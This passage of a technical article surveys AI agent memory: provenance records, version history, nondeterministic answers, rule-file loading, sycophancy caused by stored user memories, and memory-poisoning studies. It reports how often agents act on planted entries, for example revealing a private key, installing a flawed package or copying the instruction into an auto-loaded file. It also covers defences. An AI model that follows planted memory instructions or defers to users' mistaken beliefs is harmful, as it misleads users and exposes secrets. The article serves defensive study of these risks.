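They also collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A model that read the runs traced 184 of the failures, or 52%, to a memory the agent had followed. In 70 of those, the memory itself was wrong. Both counts are the model's judgements, not results of a removal test.

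The WikiTrace system links each lesson from a past run to an explanation of why that run succeeded or failed, and to the complete record of the run. The prompt includes an instruction to open these when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another or comes from a failed run. On tasks that the agent could usually solve without memory, it failed 4.5% of the time with WikiTrace and 6.5% with the same lessons but no links. An agent with no memory failed 9.7% of the time, so the two lower rates don't measure how often memory caused a failure. The agent without links also wasn't told to check its lessons, which may explain part of the difference between 4.5% and 6.5%.

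A link only helps if the original still exists. The ablation tests in *RecMem* (2026) suggest how much information a system can lose when it loses the originals. Disabling the store of original exchanges lowered the score from 81.10 to 51.88, while disabling the summaries lowered it only to 79.94.

### Memory as governed data

Bhonsle, Abraham and Govindarajan argue in *How Agentic Memory Enables Durable, Reliable AI Agents* that when memory exists only as temporary prompt text, a company can't easily audit what an agent knows, control who can access it or explain a decision. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, treats this as a reason to store its agents' memory outside the prompt, in structured records with fields for type, time, source and confidence. Software checks each candidate record before saving it, and checks which records are relevant before giving them to the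 agent.

For customer 4417, such a record might list the March chat as its source and mark the exception as high confidence. The manager could then find every exception that came from that chat, or every one older than a year, which is hard to do when the records are written as prose.

But a structured record still has to enter the prompt as text before it can affect an answer, so the shop also needs a record of what entered the prompt. The post describes traces of the agent's decisions as an evidence-backed explanation of what it did. If the agent itself writes the reasons in those traces, they have the same weakness as its other explanations. The post gives no measurements. Prompt text can have good records too. For example, a rule file under version control has an author, a date and a history for every line.

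### Version history in Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, keeps separate records of changes to memories and of reads. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each memory store appears to the agent as a folder, which it works with through its ordinary file tools. Every change creates a new version, and the old versions remain even if someone later deletes the memory. Each version also identifies the user, service account, API key or agent session that made the change, according to Anthropic's interface reference. If several employees share an API key, the record identifies only the key.

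To investigate the offer to phone customer 4417, the manager would start with the events of the session in which the agent made it. Memory reads appear there as ordinary tool calls and results, so the manager has to look for calls that read from the memory folder. The version history then shows which session wrote the note, and that session's events show what the customer had asked for. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* presents this as a way to trace what an agent learned and where it came from. These records don't show whether the agent used what it read.

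Anthropic keeps versions of the notes for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer. If the notes change often and the customer complains in August about a chat in June, the version from June may be gone unless the shop has exported it. The file now at the same path may contain different text. To undo a bad change, a developer retrieves the old version and writes its text back.

A developer can also redact an old version, such as one that contains a card number. This removes the text but keeps the record of who changed it and when. The developer has to replace or delete the current version before redacting it. Anthropic describes redaction only for versions, so the developer should check whether the session's events contain another copy. Redaction also removes evidence, because the manager can no longer read what the agent had stored at the time.

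### What ChatGPT shows its users

A ChatGPT user can check much less, because OpenAI assembles the prompt and doesn't show it. The user can open a memory summary, but OpenAI describes it as a high-level view. It may leave out details that are less relevant, don't suit the summary, or come from sources ChatGPT doesn't display individually. ChatGPT may therefore remember a fact that is missing from the summary.

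A list called Sources may also appear below an answer. It can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails that contributed to the personalisation. The user can open many of these, which restores some of the links that summarising breaks. But OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor, and the company doesn't explain how ChatGPT decides what contributed, so the list could reflect what entered the prompt or what the model reported using. The list also disappears when the user shares the chat through a link, so the recipient can't check it.

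Corrections are hard to verify for the same reason. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete its source. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, the chats and the files, and disconnect any app that contains it.

Willison argued against hidden profiles in 2025, before the summary existed. With the original saved memories, he could read every note and delete the ones that didn't help. The profile took away that control, and he objected that it could "invisibly affect the output of the models". He admitted that his own profile was a fairly sensible selection from his chats. He wanted memory limited to a single project, which OpenAI added that August. This limits which chats can influence an answer, but it doesn't identify which ones did.

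The 2026 summary addresses part of his complaint, but some users miss the older list. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user says they used saved memories as a simple way to configure ChatGPT. A person can check a list of exact instructions line by line, which is harder with a summary that changes automatically.

Users can still run a crude removal test. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create or update memories, and before starting one, the user can choose whether to personalise it, which lets it draw on existing memories. Someone in Willison's position could request the dog picture in five personalised temporary chats and five unpersonalised ones. If the Half Moon Bay sign appeared only in the personalised chats, something in the stored context probably caused it. But the unpersonalised setting switches off all memories together, along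 with custom instructions and plugins, so the comparison can't show which memory produced the sign, or whether a memory did.

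## Will the agent behave the same way next time?

The removal test needs many runs because an agent can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose customer 4417 asks on Monday whether she can return the kettle, and the agent accepts the return. On Tuesday she asks again, and the agent tells her that the 30 days are over. The two chats could have diverged for any of these reasons:

| Source of variation | Example | Does it remain if the text of her notes is fixed in the prompt? |
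|---|---|---|
| Sampling by the model | The agent offers to confirm by email in one chat but not in the other | Yes |
| The choice to search | The agent skips the lookup on Tuesday | No |
| The wording of the query | It searches for "return" on Monday and "refund" on Tuesday | No |
| The ranking of results | New notes about other customers push hers out of the top five | No |
| Changes to the store | A background process shortens her note overnight | No, until someone updates the text |
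| The harness's rules for building the prompt | A software update makes the harness cut off long notes | Yes |

With tool-based retrieval, all six sources of variation can affect how the agent answers the same question. Automatic retrieval removes only the choice of whether to search. Fixing the text in the prompt leaves only the model and the harness as sources of variation. A tester can also rule out the harness by saving a whole prompt and resending it unchanged.

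### One prompt, several answers

A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

Hosted models' answers to the same prompt still vary at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the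 model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token. A provider can keep the order the same for every batch size, with some loss of speed, but its customers can't.

Average scores hide much of this variation. *MemCode* (2026) ran its memory system six times on 1,540 LoCoMo questions at temperature zero, and the total varied by only 13 correct answers. The first two runs differed by one correct answer, but their scores by question type show that at least five questions changed between right and wrong. The answer to a customer's question can therefore change from right to wrong even when the average is stable.

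Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency task by task. They gave 15 models each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature. The researchers scored each task with this formula and then averaged the scores:

$$\text{consistency} = (2p - 1)^2$$

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the formula measures only how consistently the agent gets the same result. Rabanser and colleagues describe consistency as low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

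The agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. The order can matter a lot with memory, because notes are of little use to an agent that opens them after refusing a return. Some models were also sensitive to rephrasing, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". With automatic retrieval, rephrasing can also change which notes the search returns.

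Longer tasks give the agent more chances to act differently from one run to the next. *ARIA* (2026) ran an agent five times on each of six scenarios for testing a car's infotainment screens. Scenarios of one to three steps ended the same way every time, while those of more than seven steps were less stable, mostly because some runs never finished. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran an agent three times on each of 32 easy planning and scheduling problems. The agent solved 18 at least once but only 7 all three times. Neither study varied the memory, but each lookup adds a step, so tool-based retrieval probably makes an agent's behavior somewhat less repeatable even when it finds the right text.

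### Related tasks that receive different memories

A retrieval system can also give two similar tasks different memories. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Memorix* before presenting a remedy. They tested their own system, so their comparisons with other products need some caution.

One test used 19 records of past coding work that were relevant to 48 later tasks. The best retrieval system, MemOS, returned 15 of the records (79%) in the first search of every related task. OpenViking did so for 12 records (63%) and Mem0 for 11 (58%). Each of the other records was missing from the first search of at least one related task. Between 8% and 27% of the tasks needed at least one more request, and some never received the relevant record.

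The test shows that a developer can't assume a memory that helped with one bug will reach the agent when it works on a related one. It compares differently worded tasks, so it doesn't measure how often a system returns different results for the same query.

### The same rules in differently named files

In-context memory depends on the harness's own rules. Zhang and colleagues tested this with nine small tasks, each of which required the agent to follow one rule from a rule file. They delivered the same rules in different ways, with four runs of each. The table shows how many of the four runs followed each rule in five of the eight arrangements, using the paper's labels for the rules. Claude Code, Pi and Aider are all coding harnesses, and Pi and Aider ran the same DeepSeek model.

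| Rule | Claude Code, CLAUDE.md | Claude Code, AGENTS.md | Pi | Aider, file loaded | Aider, file not loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `indent` | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| `no-os.system` | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| `js-header` | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| `chkpoint` | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| `glob-version` | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| `final-marker` | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| `test-first` | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| `yaml-priority` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
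| `indent-conflict` | 4 | 4 | 4 | Task failed | 4 |

Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md but ignores AGENTS.md. Renaming the file to AGENTS.md reduced the number of runs that followed the rule from 32 of 36 to 14 of 36, and three rules went from being followed in all four runs to none. If the name made no difference, four successes and four failures would split this cleanly between the two names only once in 35 times, so three such results are hard to attribute to luck. The two rules unaffected by the renaming are ones that the DeepSeek model followed without seeing them, and Claude may have done the same.

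A developer who knows which file name Claude Code looks for could have predicted the failures. But a missing rule file produces no error message, so a team that switches harnesses may not notice until the agent starts breaking its rules.

Loading the file isn't always enough either. With the same rules and model, the agent followed `chkpoint` in every run in Pi but in only one of four in Aider. For `indent-conflict`, the model in Aider produced text that obeyed the rule, but Aider expects edits in a different format, so the task failed. The agent didn't follow `yaml-priority`, which tests whether it obeys the rule marked as most important, in any arrangement. Vercel's results also changed with an instruction's wording, so a developer should repeat such tests after changing the harness, the file or the phrasing.

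### Documents for the wrong version

A memory store often contains several versions of the same document. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this with 212 tasks in which a model had to complete code for a particular version of the charting library Matplotlib or the machine learning library Torch.

| Documents in the prompt | Matplotlib tasks passed | Torch tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Right version only | 65.9% | 75.6% |
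| None | 58.7% | 71.1% |
| Wrong versions only | 52.7% | 37.8% |

On Torch, the agent solved two more of the 45 tasks when given the right documents and 15 fewer when given the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which outdated code fails, so the loss would be smaller in everyday programming. But a shop's agent can have the same problem. If its document store still holds last year's returns page, the agent may retrieve it and confidently give a wrong answer, when without the page it might have asked a colleague.

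The retrieval systems seldom delivered only the right version. OpenViking did so on 3.3% of tasks and MemOS on 0.9%, while Mem0 mixed right and wrong versions on every task. Similarity search can confuse two editions of a manual just as it can confuse customers 4417 and 4471.

Memorix delivered only the right version every time and passed 68.4% of all tasks, compared with 60.4% for Mem0, 53.3% for OpenViking and 51.9% for MemOS. The paper reports that a model given no documents passes 61.3%, which is higher than all three rivals. On Torch, Memorix's 71.1% only matches the score with no documents, so its advantage there came entirely from keeping out the wrong documents.

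The comparison favours Memorix in one respect, because a separate agent chose the documents Memorix would deliver before each task, while the other systems searched once. A plain filter on the version number might have closed much of the gap.

### A selection with its own identifier

Memorix is built on the idea that what an agent should read depends mostly on the project it is working on, and much less on the latest question. The selection can therefore be made once, in advance:

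1. Memorix stores each file under a *hash*, a code calculated from the file's contents. An edited file gets a new hash, and the old version stays available.
2. An agent selects the files that a project needs. Memorix records the exact version of each one and calculates an identifier for the selection.
3. Memorix combines one or more selections into an *environment*, which has an identifier too. Two projects can share a selection of general rules and differ in the rest.
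4. A pointer in the project makes the environment's files appear in a folder called `.memory`.
5. When a source file changes, Memorix marks the selection as out of date. The agent keeps the old files until the user accepts the update, and moving the pointer back restores an earlier environment.

The shop could freeze its returns policy and product manuals in this way. If an employee rewrote the policy on Monday evening, the agent would still have the old one on Tuesday, and the manager could choose when to switch. That makes the agent more predictable, but it would keep giving customers the old terms until somebody accepted the change.

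Zhang and colleagues tested Memorix on 99 programming tasks from 12 projects. All the memory systems received the same 300 records of earlier work, and a DeepSeek model did the tasks.

| System | Tasks resolved | Cost per task, including preparation | Time to build the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorix | 64.6% | $0.10 | 2.2 hours |
| MemOS | 59.6% | $9.94 | 84.5 hours |
| OpenViking | 57.6% | $0.88 | 8.4 hours |
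| Mem0 | 50.5% | $0.50 | 27.2 hours |
| No memory | 44.4% | $0.09 | None |

Memorix's cost advantage is large and probably real, because it processes the records far less in advance. Its lead in accuracy is less secure. Memorix resolved five more tasks than MemOS, and all of that lead comes from one project, the mathematics library SymPy, where Memorix resolved 15 of 26 tasks and no other system resolved more than 9. On the other 73 tasks, MemOS resolved one or two more than Memorix.

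The paper doesn't report repeated runs of this test either, so it can't show whether agents with a fixed selection produce the same result more often. They may not, because the agent in this test still used ordinary file tools to read the `.memory` folder and could open different files each time. The environment's identifier records what the agent could read, so the developer still needs a delivery record to find out what it actually read.

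Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less suitable when the relevant material keeps changing, as in an open-ended search. Customer notes are also this kind of material, since a new chat can change them at any time.

### Memory and agreement with the user

As an agent learns more about a user, its answers to unrelated questions can change. Suppose a customer has said in several chats that limescale means a kettle is faulty. If she later asks whether limescale counts as a fault, an agent that remembers these remarks may agree and approve a refund, even though it would correctly tell a stranger that it doesn't. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*. *PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes three ways stored memories cause it: the model repeats a belief the user holds, flatters the user's view of themselves, or defers to expertise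 the user claims to have.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 people at American colleges used a chatbot for their everyday questions, averaging about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts in which an online community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a participant's conversation history in the prompt, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history.

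| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the history (points) | Change with the profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. This may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Some of the effect has nothing to do with the user, because filling the prompt with unrelated synthetic chats increased sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and by 9 points in Gemini.

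Memory can also change how an agent frames a subject. Two of the models wrote explanations of political topics with and without each participant's chat history, and the participants rated them. With the history, the explanations moved closer to a participant's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer those views from the chats.

### Extracted memories and full conversations

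Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, separated the text of the memory from the instructions around it. They generated conversations in which a user holds a mistaken belief about science or medicine, or a moral view that most people reject. A model then answered a related question with either the whole conversation in its prompt or only what a memory system had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the answer the user's belief supported.

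On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases with the full conversation, 18.1% with Zep's memories, 34.3% with MemOS's and 41.2% with Mem0's. On the science questions, it switched in no more than 4% of cases under any arrangement, which is reassuring for plain factual questions, at least with a strong model.

They then combined each kind of text with different instructions. These are the rates on the moral questions:

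| Text in the prompt | Minimal instructions | A memory system's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted memories | 27.7% | 31.2% |

The extracted text has the larger effect, but the instructions matter too. Just presenting an ordinary conversation as a set of memories raised the rate by almost nine points.

Bensal and colleagues blame extraction, mainly because it tends to keep the user's claims and drop the assistant's replies. In the shop, the memory might be "customer believes limescale is a fault", without the agent's explanation that it isn't. When the assistant pushed back in the original chat instead of supporting the user, Mem0's rate fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%, while Zep's fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%. Replacing Mem0's extraction with summaries that kept both sides of the conversation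 reduced its rate from 41.0% to 12.8%, without lowering its score on a test of factual recall.

Keeping the full conversation doesn't always avoid the problem. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked factual questions after chats in which the user had mentioned something misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the answer the misleading remark suggested in 18.7% of cases with no memory, 32.7% with the full dialogue and 32.0% to 42.7% with seven memory systems. The full dialogue did about as badly as the best memory system. This may be because the assistant seldom corrected the user in these dialogues, so the full text contained little that extraction could lose.

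The same study tested preferences that users had later changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated preference in 16.3% of cases with the full dialogue, 41.4% with Mem0 and 48.6% with another system, LightMem. With Mem0, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, was right 53% of the time when it received only the new preference and 26% when it received both the old and new ones.

Simple instructions were a poor remedy. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate, it handled conflicts between memory and evidence better but scored 13 to 21 points lower on questions that called for personalisation. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average scores by 10 to 28 points across all four arrangements they tried.

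How the memory reaches the model therefore matters, but these studies mostly compare condensed memories with full conversations, and none tests tool-based retrieval on its own. A model that has to request a user's profile might not open it for a question about limescale, and would then answer as it would for anyone else. The closest they come to such a test is MemGPT, one of Xiang and colleagues' seven systems, where DeepSeek's rate was 42.7%. But MemGPT also keeps some facts about the user in the prompt, so that figure is weak evidence about memory the model has to fetch.

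### Freezing the memory

To tell whether the memory caused a change in behaviour, a tester has to keep the memory fixed. For the support agent, that means saving a copy of the store and everything else that can affect the answer. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) records details such as the model's identifier, the prompt template, the environment and the version of the grading software with each test result. If the agent's memory is searchable, the tester also needs to save the search index, because a new embedding model can rank the same notes differently.

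The date can change the agent's answer and is easy to forget. Customer 4417 could return her kettle until 1 July, so if the shop repeats her June chat in August with the current date in the prompt, the agent should refuse the return. *ContractBench* (2026) avoids this kind of problem with a virtual clock.

The agent may also write to its memory during a test, so each run has to start from a fresh copy. To check the copying, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) restores each snapshot five times and compares hashes of the results. This check caught all 45 changes that the researchers introduced on purpose. It can't detect anything the snapshot left out, such as order records that the shop keeps in a separate database.

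### Replaying a chat

*Chronicle* (2026) records every point at which an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. A tester can then rerun some of those steps and take the others from the recording. As in the removal test, the shop can replay the recorded file reads to test only how the agent uses its notes, or let the tools run on the frozen store to also test whether the agent finds them.

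*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses recorded tool results to compare an old model with a new one on real past cases. This works as long as both models make the same requests. If the old model opened `customer_notes.md` and the new one searches for "refund terms", the recording contains no result for that search, so the tester has to run it on the frozen store.

### Comparing the results

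Suppose the agent offered customer 4417 an email confirmation more reliably in March than it does in June. The memory has grown since then, but the provider has also released a new model. The shop can separate the two by running the same question 20 times with each combination of store and model. With invented numbers, the counts of email offers might be:

| | March store | June store |
|---|---|---|
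| March model | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| June model | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Changing the model reduces the number of offers by one in either column, which could easily be chance. Changing the store reduces it by ten in either row, so the manager should look at what the agent has written to the store since March. This test needs the March model, which the provider may have withdrawn, and a copy of the March store, which the shop must have saved at the time.

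When a model grades the answers, the grading adds variation. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), GPT-5.4's success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points over three complete runs. Grading one fixed set of runs three times gave a standard deviation of 0.95 points. A tester can measure this variation by grading the same saved answers more than once, or avoid it by counting something simple, such as how many answers mention email.

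It also helps to find out which questions vary. In *ContractBench*, 8 of 33 tasks caused most of the variation between runs, and the other 25 hardly varied. The shop could run every question a few times and then spend most of its budget on the unstable ones.

Testing with a frozen store shows only how the agent behaves with one day's memories. To follow an agent whose memory keeps growing, the shop could save a copy of the store every month and test the agent with each copy, using the same questions. Some answers should depend on the customer, such as how long she has to return a kettle. Others should be the same for everyone, such as whether limescale is a fault. If answers that should be the same begin to differ between customers, the stored memories are affecting the agent where they shouldn't.

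## What happens when a stored memory is false, planted or shown to the wrong user?

Suppose the shop's memory contains a note that customers should send returns to 12 Mill Lane, but the address is wrong. Customer 4417's kettle could then go to a stranger. A model may have misread a chat about one repair and turned it into a general rule, or the address may have been correct until the shop moved its warehouse in May. The agent may also have copied the address from an email by someone who wanted the parcels.

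| | Rule file or profile | Automatic retrieval | Memory behind a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the note enters the prompt | On every call | When a message resembles it | When the model fetches it |
| How someone might notice it | By reading the file or profile | By checking saved search results, if the harness keeps them | By checking the tool log, once the model has fetched it |
| How to remove it | Edit the file, or correct the profile and the chats behind it | Delete the entry and any entries made from it | Edit the file by its path |

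Suppose a stored note gives the wrong address for returns, and 30 of the 200 customers who write in one day ask about returns. A rule file puts the wrong address in all 200 chats but does harm only in those 30. If the agent has to fetch the note with a tool, it might open it in 27 of the 30, so nearly as many parcels go to the wrong place. The choice matters more for a note that is rarely needed. A wrong address for returned freezers could sit in its own file for months before a customer asks about it, while any employee who reads a rule file might spot the error there. A profile that nobody can read in full doesn't have that advantage.

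Repeated summarising can also do harm by dropping a warning. In an example from Du, it removes an agent's instruction never to call the production database directly.

Outdated facts are hard to catch because they were once true. In an example from *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), one agent updates a customer's shipping address while another keeps retrieving the old one. A process that revises memories as time passes, like ChatGPT's, would also miss the shop's move, because the note doesn't include the date when the address stops being valid.

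### Planted entries that the harness retrieves

Researchers have studied deliberately planted entries far more than honest mistakes. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed one planted entry through five memory systems while the agent went on with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The agent met the planted text once, in its first task. Before each later task, the harness retrieved memories and put them in the prompt, so this was a test of automatic retrieval. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Luna:

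| System | Stored the entry | Entry in the prompt on later tasks | Agent acted on it in later tasks | The same, with refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |

For the last column, Yang and colleagues refined the planted text separately for each system. Graphiti stored the entry almost every time, but it returns only facts about relations between things, so the entry was often missing from its results. Mem0 lost many entries when it extracted facts from the session. The same kind of loss makes Mem0 less accurate on ordinary questions, so its lower rate isn't purely a strength.

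In sequences of up to 60 tasks, the agent acted on the planted entry less and less often with the other four systems, but with Letta the rate was still about 15% more than 30 tasks later. Yang and colleagues link this to the part of Letta's memory that always stays in the prompt. But when they first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the entry reached the prompt in only 8% of Letta's later tasks, down from 56%, and the agent never acted on it. They suggest that existing memories affected what Letta moved into that permanent part.

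Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested personal assistants that handle email and calendars, using five memory systems and four models. The systems stored about 98% of the planted entries, and the agents acted on about 60%. Torres and colleagues describe retrieval as matching the user's request with stored memories, so this too is mostly evidence about automatic retrieval. The agents were least affected with ExpeL, which presents memories as examples of past work instead of facts, but they still acted on 28% to 63% of the entries, depending on the model.

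How a system writes its memories also affects how many false ones it saves. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) compared assistants that use a tool to save memories with assistants whose memories a separate model writes. With GPT-5.5 as the assistant, 99.8% of false preferences and beliefs were saved when it used a tool and 75.0% when a separate model wrote the memories. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 64.2% and 13.6%. The separate model received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so a false claim had to appear in the reply before it could be saved. Replacing that model with another could lower the average rate from 63.8% to as little as 24.3%.

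In the main test of memory reading, another model chose which memories to add to the prompt before the assistant answered. Retrieval was therefore automatic again, even when the assistant had saved the memory with a tool. The planted memory reached the prompt for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once it was there, the assistants acted on it in 42% to 89% of related cases and 0% to 17% of unrelated ones.

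Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 cases each on the ChatGPT and Claude websites, and both products saved the false memory in 24. They chose cases that had already worked in their simulation, so the result shows that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

### Planted entries in an agent's files

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested files that Claude Code and Codex load automatically and files that the agent must choose to open. They put a false instruction in the file themselves and ran each case ten times.

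| Model | Reveal a private key (file loaded automatically) | Install a flawed old package (file the agent opens) | Recommend a credit card (file the agent opens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The columns differ in both the file and the instruction, so they can't show which kind of file is riskier. But a false entry can still do harm when the agent has to open a file to see it. The file that loads automatically included a line telling the agent to read the others, and the agent often did.

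Even a model that recognises a false entry may not delete it. Opus never recommended the credit card, but when Gadgil and colleagues ran several sessions in a row, the instruction was still in the file after nine out of ten sequences. In one reply, Opus identified the lines as a likely attack and asked the user whether to delete them. Haiku deleted them in four out of ten sequences. Asking first is reasonable, since an agent that deletes anything suspicious could delete a real note. But if nobody answers, the entry remains for the next session, which may use a weaker model.

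Getting false text into these files was harder. In early trials, Gadgil and colleagues seldom got an agent to change its instruction files by showing it outside text. This is consistent with the high rates Pulipaka and colleagues found, because a chat assistant's memory tool is meant to save facts about the user.

None of these four studies compares placing an entry in the prompt with having the model fetch the same entry through a tool, with everything else unchanged, so their rates can't show which arrangement is safer.

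### Removing an entry and its copies

If the wrong address is in one file, an employee can open that file by its path and correct the address, but conversations already under way may still contain the old text.

A correction can still fail if it isn't loaded into the conversation. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code keeps notes for itself in an index and in topic files, which it reads when needed. In every conversation, it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first. If someone adds "Mill Lane is wrong" at line 210 and leaves the address at line 12, the next conversation will contain the false line without the correction. Replacing the false line is safer than adding a second one.

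Profiles are harder to correct. If an employee deletes the address from a profile, the address can return when a background process rebuilds the profile from old chats. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that even deleting a memory file leaves copies in transcripts, summaries and embeddings.

For the refined text, Yang and colleagues measured how often such copies were involved when the planted entry reached the prompt in later tasks. At least some of the text came from a later copy in 37% to 63% of these tasks, depending on the system. In those cases, deleting only the original just before the task would have left false text in the prompt.

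Copies can also end up in more prominent places. In Gadgil and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 never installed the flawed package, but it moved the instruction from a file it had to open into AGENTS.md, which Codex loads in every session. Haiku revealed the private key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second ones. By the second session, the project already contained code from the first, which someone who cleaned only the memory file would have missed. The researchers think this code made the instruction look normal.

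To remove the wrong address, the shop should therefore search for "Mill Lane" in every file, summary and saved chat instead of just correcting the note where someone found it. A text search will miss a copy that says "the old warehouse", but links from each memory to its source can also help find such copies.

### Defences and the memories they lose

Developers can block false entries when the agent saves them, when the harness retrieves them, or both. Pulipaka and colleagues told the assistant not to follow instructions in outside text to save memories. Torres and colleagues combined a strict saving policy with a second check on each retrieved memory. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents with several kinds of memory store, so its averages don't describe any one arrangement. It compared a filter for unusual memories with a method that cleans them.

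| Defence | Without it | With it | Effect on useful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised instructions (Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.5) | 99.8% saved | 1.2% saved | Still saved memories when users asked |
| Saving policy and check (Torres and colleagues) | About 60% acted on | Under 12% for three models, 20% for the fourth | Recall score fell by up to 0.04 in the system reported in detail |
| Filter for unusual memories (*MemPoison*) | 55% to 67% misled | 43% misled | 94% accuracy on clean tasks, against 91% to 97% undefended |
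| Cleaning of memories (*MemPoison*) | 55% to 67% misled | 27% misled | 93% accuracy on clean tasks |

The small losses in the last column may be underestimates. Pulipaka and colleagues checked only memories that users had explicitly asked the assistant to save, not facts it should save on its own. An average recall score can also hide the loss of one important note. For example, a strict filter could reject customer 4417's message "contact me by email, not by phone" because it comes from outside the system and contains an instruction.

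The results also depend on the model that does the filtering. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, Torres and colleagues' strictest saving policy let through 77% of planted entries, compared with an average of 15% with the other three models. Under their mildest policy, Llama blocked many legitimate memories. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), which tested agents that work with health records, reported the same difficulty with its trust threshold, where one setting can reject every entry and another can miss subtle attacks.

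Attackers can also adapt to defences. When Pulipaka and colleagues redesigned their attack for the defended prompt, the share of false memories that Kimi K2.6 saved rose from 6.2% to 64.6%. Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence.

A filter that reads the text has a more basic limit, because a false returns address looks just like a real one. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes judging entries by their origin. When an entry is written, the software records where it came from, and that origin determines which actions the entry can authorise. The shop could let the agent store an address from an email but not give it to customers until an employee had confirmed it. The software has to keep the record of origin when entries are summarised, or text from a stranger's email will later look like the agent's own note. The paper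 reports no successful attacks with eight models and no loss of legitimate use, while existing defences let through up to 68% of attacks. These results need independent confirmation because the paper tests its own design on its own benchmark.

Logs of tool calls are a poor way to detect planted memories automatically. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) found that legitimate uses of memory leave the same trace in these logs as planted memories do.

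### Whose memories can the agent read?

A true note can also do harm if it reaches the wrong person. With memory in the prompt, this happens when the harness loads the wrong customer's record. With tools, the model can also request the wrong record. If the notes tool accepts any customer number, the model could swap two digits and fetch customer 4471's notes during customer 4417's chat.

The harness should therefore take the customer number from the login and let the model choose only among that customer's notes. In a database, the request could look like this:

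```
SELECT text FROM notes
WHERE note_id = 88 AND customer_id = 4417
```

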